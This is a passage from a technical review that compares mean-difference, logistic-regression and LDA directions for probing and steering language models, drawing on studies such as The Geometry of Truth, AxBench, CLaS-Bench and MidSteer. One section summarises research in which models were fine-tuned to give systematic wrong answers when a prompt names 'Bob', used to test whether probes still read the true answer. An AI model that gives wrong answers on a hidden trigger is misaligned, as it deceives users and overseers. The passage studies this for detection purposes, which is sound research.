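| x₁ + 2x₂ | 62.4% | +1 | −0.71 |

The mean difference raises every score by the same amount. The discriminant direction works better if the model reads the concept exactly as the best classifier does, but it has no effect on the third score and lowers the fourth.

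The two directions also have different side effects. Adding (2, 0) to every minus input moves the minus cloud exactly onto the plus cloud. Along the discriminant direction, adding (1, −1) is enough to raise the best classifier's average score from −1, the minus average, to 1, the plus average. But this centres the cloud at (0, −1), so x₁ has moved only halfway to the plus average, and x₂ has dropped by 1 even though it gives no information about the class. If x₂ carries another concept, the output may change with respect to that concept too.

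### Why the mean difference is the safe choice

Belrose showed in a 2023 EleutherAI blog post that the pattern in the table is general. A linear score can predict the labels better than a constant guess only if its average is higher in the positive class, so its weights must have a positive dot product with the mean difference. A step along the mean difference therefore raises every such score.

No other direction has this guarantee. Any other direction has a component at right angles to the mean difference, and a score can have a large negative weight on that component and still do better than a constant guess. For example, the score x₁ + 100x₂ classifies 50.4 percent of inputs correctly, but a step of length 1 along the discriminant direction lowers the score by 70. A later post by EleutherAI derives a similar result for erasure.

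Belrose considers the worst case because labels may not match what the model represents. People who label statements as true or false have misconceptions, and the model may use a concept that only correlates with truth. The theorem assumes only that the model's own linear score predicts the given labels better than a constant guess.

The guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size. It is also no longer relevant if we know the model's weights for the concept, because the best step is then along those weights. Training rewards accurate predictions, so a model might well use a concept in almost the same way as the best classifier. The discriminant direction would then have the stronger effect, as in the first row of the table. We need experiments to find out how models actually respond.

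### True and false statements in LLaMA-2

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the two kinds of direction on simple factual statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. They trained probes on the vectors LLaMA-2 models produce at the end of each statement. One probe was a logistic regression, and another used the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements.

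The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate. Logistic regression was more accurate in the smallest model (7B), but not in the 13B and 70B models. After training on number comparisons that used both "larger" and "smaller", probes of either kind correctly classified over 95 percent of statements about Spanish vocabulary in the larger models.

Marks and Tegmark used the LDA direction, which is the mean difference multiplied by the inverse covariance, only when they tested a probe on new statements from its own training dataset. For other datasets, they used the mean difference alone.

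To measure causal effect, they showed the model two labelled statements about Spanish words and a third without a label, and asked whether the third was true. They then added the probe's direction to the vectors at the end of the third statement if it was false, or subtracted it if it was true. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model reversed its answer and was as confident as it normally is.

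| Training statements | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
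| "Larger than" | logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Probable and improbable text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the mean difference has a much larger effect in every row. In the 70B model, the gap is small for most of the truth probes, and logistic regression trained on cities does slightly better at turning true statements into false ones.

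Part of the gap may come from the difference in step length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For logistic regression, the step's length is therefore the length of the mean difference times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In the example with two clouds, the logistic regression step is (1, −1), with length 1.41, and the mean difference is (2, 0), with length 2. The experiment therefore does not show how well logistic regression would have done with a step as long as the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark also did not steer with the covariance-corrected direction.

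The last two rows show that a direction can change a model's answers about truth without representing truth. The training texts in these rows ended in either a likely or an unlikely word and were not factual claims. Probes trained on them classified some sets of true and false statements worse than chance, yet the mean difference from these texts changed the 13B model's answers considerably. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true statements about Spanish words are also much more probable than false ones.

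### Reading the truth from models trained to make mistakes

The mean difference is also fairly robust as a classifier when conditions change. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, models given "Bob" prompts accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the "Alice" questions and tested whether the probes still identified the correct answer on the hardest quarter of the "Bob" questions.

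The mean difference scored 0.69, logistic regression 0.68 and LDA 0.60 on a scale where 0 represents a probe that follows Bob's errors and 1 represents a probe trained on correct labels. Logistic regression did better than the mean difference on sentiment, science questions and inference between sentences, but worse on all five arithmetic tasks.

The best method was a logistic regression on two vectors for each question, one with the answer "true" appended and one with "false". It scored 0.75, and the mean difference scored 0.72 on the same pairs. The choice of input therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between these two estimators. Mallen and colleagues tested only whether probes can read the correct answer, so their results do not show which direction would make a model give it.

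### Detecting 500 concepts and steering towards them

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering on the same 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They fitted each method to 144 examples per concept, using vectors from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For detection, they measured AUROC on new passages. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

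| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference steers more than twice as well. Step size is less likely to explain the steering gap here than in the LLaMA-2 experiment, because Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept and method. They chose the best strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

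A difference in style between the two classes of training passages may have hurt the probe, but it also affects the class averages, so it does not clearly favour either method. GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages that contained the concept, and Gemma wrote those that did not. A probe could therefore learn to distinguish the two models' styles, and pushing Gemma towards GPT-4o-mini's style would not make it write about a bridge.

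Both methods do far worse than prompting the model to include the concept. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to make passages about it more probable. ReFT-r1's score suggests that some directions work much better than the mean difference, but finding them requires training on the model's output.

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions without labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the AxBench benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled data to choose among the learned directions, the method came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. This result changes the ranking of sparse autoencoders but not the comparison between mean differences and probes.

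### Making a model answer in another language

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) adds LDA to the comparison. It gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 70 questions in each of 32 languages and tries to make the model answer in a chosen language. The score, out of 100, is again a harmonic mean, this time of the share of answers in the chosen language and their relevance to the question.

| Target language | Mean difference | Linear probe | LDA | Prompt in English |
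|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.6 | 92.3 | 87.6 | 60.4 |
| French | 96.4 | 89.7 | 23.3 | 66.8 |
| German | 95.4 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| Greek | 88.4 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 82.3 |
| Swahili | 49.8 | 8.4 | 6.2 | 83.8 |
| Average of 32 | 84.5 | 48.6 | 23.6 | 67.7 |

The success of the mean difference fits the earlier result for mean shifts in XLM-R. The probe scores almost as high as the mean difference for a few languages, including English (95.7 against 95.9), but far lower for most others.

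The methods used different amounts of data. The mean difference used 10 million tokens per language, while LDA used 100,000 per language and the probe used 100,000 samples per class. LDA is especially sensitive to sampling error, so more data might have helped it. It scored exactly 0 in German, Hindi and Indonesian, which looks more like a failed estimate or a badly chosen strength than a weak effect. The benchmark is good evidence that the mean difference is easier to use, but weaker evidence about how well the ideal LDA direction would work.

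### From one direction to the other in small steps

Comparing two directions does not show whether something between them would work better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore tested a whole range of directions, given by

(V + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where V is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages. In the example with two clouds, this formula gives the direction (1 + λ, −1). With λ = 0 this is the discriminant direction, (1, −1). With λ = 1 it is (2, −1), and as λ grows it approaches the mean difference, (1, 0).

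A strong push changes much more than the concept, so they also compared all the directions at strengths that changed the model's next-word probabilities by the same small amount after unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. This removes the problem with step length in the LLaMA-2 experiment, but pushes that affect predictions on neutral text equally may still affect other tasks by different amounts.

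The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and the concepts were the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review. In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the direction that classified best. A separate test at ten depths in each model gave the predicted order in 59 of 60 cases.

For sentiment, a direction between the two ends of the range had an effect 27 to 56 percent stronger than the mean difference. But this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched, and it also depended on the layer and on how the researchers applied the push. Steering consistently worked better towards the mean-difference end of the range, but the best point varied too much to recommend a particular λ. These results apply to directions computed from this formula, and a trained logistic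 regression may give a different one.

Sadeghi and Becker then tested whether directions from one model work in another. They fitted linear maps between the two models' vectors for neutral text. A steering direction shifts a model's vectors, so the map from the first model to the second can convert it directly. A probe turns a vector into a number, so using it on the second model's vectors requires the reverse map, which converts them into the first model's space.

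Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. The mean difference kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance.

In the same study, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown" on factual questions. The models declined to answer more often, but steering rarely corrected their mistakes, even on questions they sometimes answered correctly without it. The share of questions declined rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where a model had given varying wrong answers, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had kept repeating the same wrong answer.

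### Where probe directions do as well or better

The choice of direction hardly matters when the two nearly coincide. For compassion, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.98 to 0.99 between the logistic regression and mean-difference directions in a Llama and a Qwen model. For honesty, the average was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

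A penalty on the probe's weights can also bring its direction closer to the mean difference. When the weights start at zero and the classes are equally common, the first training step points along the mean difference, and a strong penalty keeps the weights near that direction. Two studies that report steering "with a probe" may therefore have used quite different directions.

*Activation Steering* suggests that logistic regression may be preferable when the classes overlap, because it still finds the direction that separates them best. This reason concerns classification, and the cosines are not evidence that the direction steers better. The probe has a practical advantage, though, because its decision boundary can determine which tokens need steering, so the others can stay unchanged.

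A probe most clearly outperformed the mean difference in the earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where it made film reviews much more joyful than the mean difference did. That probe was trained on far more examples than the 144 in AxBench, which may have helped, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

High probe accuracy can also be a sign that a direction is worth testing. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed one direction from each of three models to see whether they would flip their answers less often. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. Even the direction with a score of 0.632 predicted the behaviour significantly better than chance. Because each direction came from a different model, differences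 between the models could also explain these results.

Probe accuracy is a less dependable guide to which layer to steer. In the speech recogniser Whisper, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found almost no correlation across layers between how accurately a probe predicted the speaker's gender and how much steering with class averages helped. The probe was most accurate at layer 9, but steering worked best at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, with the probe most accurate at layer 13 and steering most effective at layer 12.

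How well a direction separates the classes can be similarly misleading. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) fitted mean-difference, logistic-regression and LDA directions to 36 datasets. Separation along the mean difference correlated strongly with separation along the logistic-regression direction, but not significantly with separation along the LDA direction. Good separation along the LDA direction is therefore weak evidence that the classes separate well along the mean difference, which researchers usually use for steering.

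*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction, including probe weights and the mean difference, in models that reuse the same layers several times. All seven changed the output, but none consistently increased the number of correct answers, as intended. The tests were small, and one had only 12 tasks.

### Reading along one direction and moving along another

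These comparisons use the same direction to measure the concept and to change the vector, whereas LEACE measures the concept along the discriminant direction and changes the vector along the mean difference. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to steering. Ordinary steering erases a concept by subtracting a vector's component along the mean difference. *MidSteer* proves that this is identical to LEACE if the vectors are centred and whitened, because whitening makes the two directions the same. Without whitening, ordinary steering still erases the concept, as COV does, but changes the vectors more than necessary.

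Subtracting the component twice reverses the concept instead of erasing it. In the example with two clouds, ordinary steering turns x₁ into −x₁, while the LEACE version, *LEACE-Switch*, turns it into 2x₂ − x₁. Both exchange the class averages. x₁ and x₂ normally rise together, but after ordinary steering one falls as the other rises, so later layers receive vectors unlike those in training. LEACE-Switch preserves the normal relation, and its average squared change is 8 instead of 12.

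Reversal works in both directions, which is often unwanted. When Gaintseva and colleagues used it to turn horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL, requests for motorcycles also stopped producing them reliably. Their main method, MidSteer, avoids this by measuring only the source concept, again along its discriminant direction. It then moves the vector by the difference between the two concepts' covariances with the representations. If the target concept has zero covariance with them, the formula reduces to LEACE. On motorcycle requests, the motorcycle score stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer but fell to about 53 with the other two methods.

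They also tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. The table shows the results at the highest strength in the main comparison.

| Method | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Ordinary steering | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

Ordinary steering and LEACE-Switch both move the vectors along the mean difference but measure the concept differently, so comparing them shows how much the covariance correction helps. The difference is much smaller at a strength of 3 than at 5. At 3, ordinary steering kept unrelated concepts almost intact, with a score of 8.45, but toxicity was still 0.369, compared with 0.344 for LEACE-Switch and 0.309 for MidSteer. Both strengths are above the values for which the theorems prove that the change is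 minimal, which are 2 for a reversal and 1 for MidSteer.
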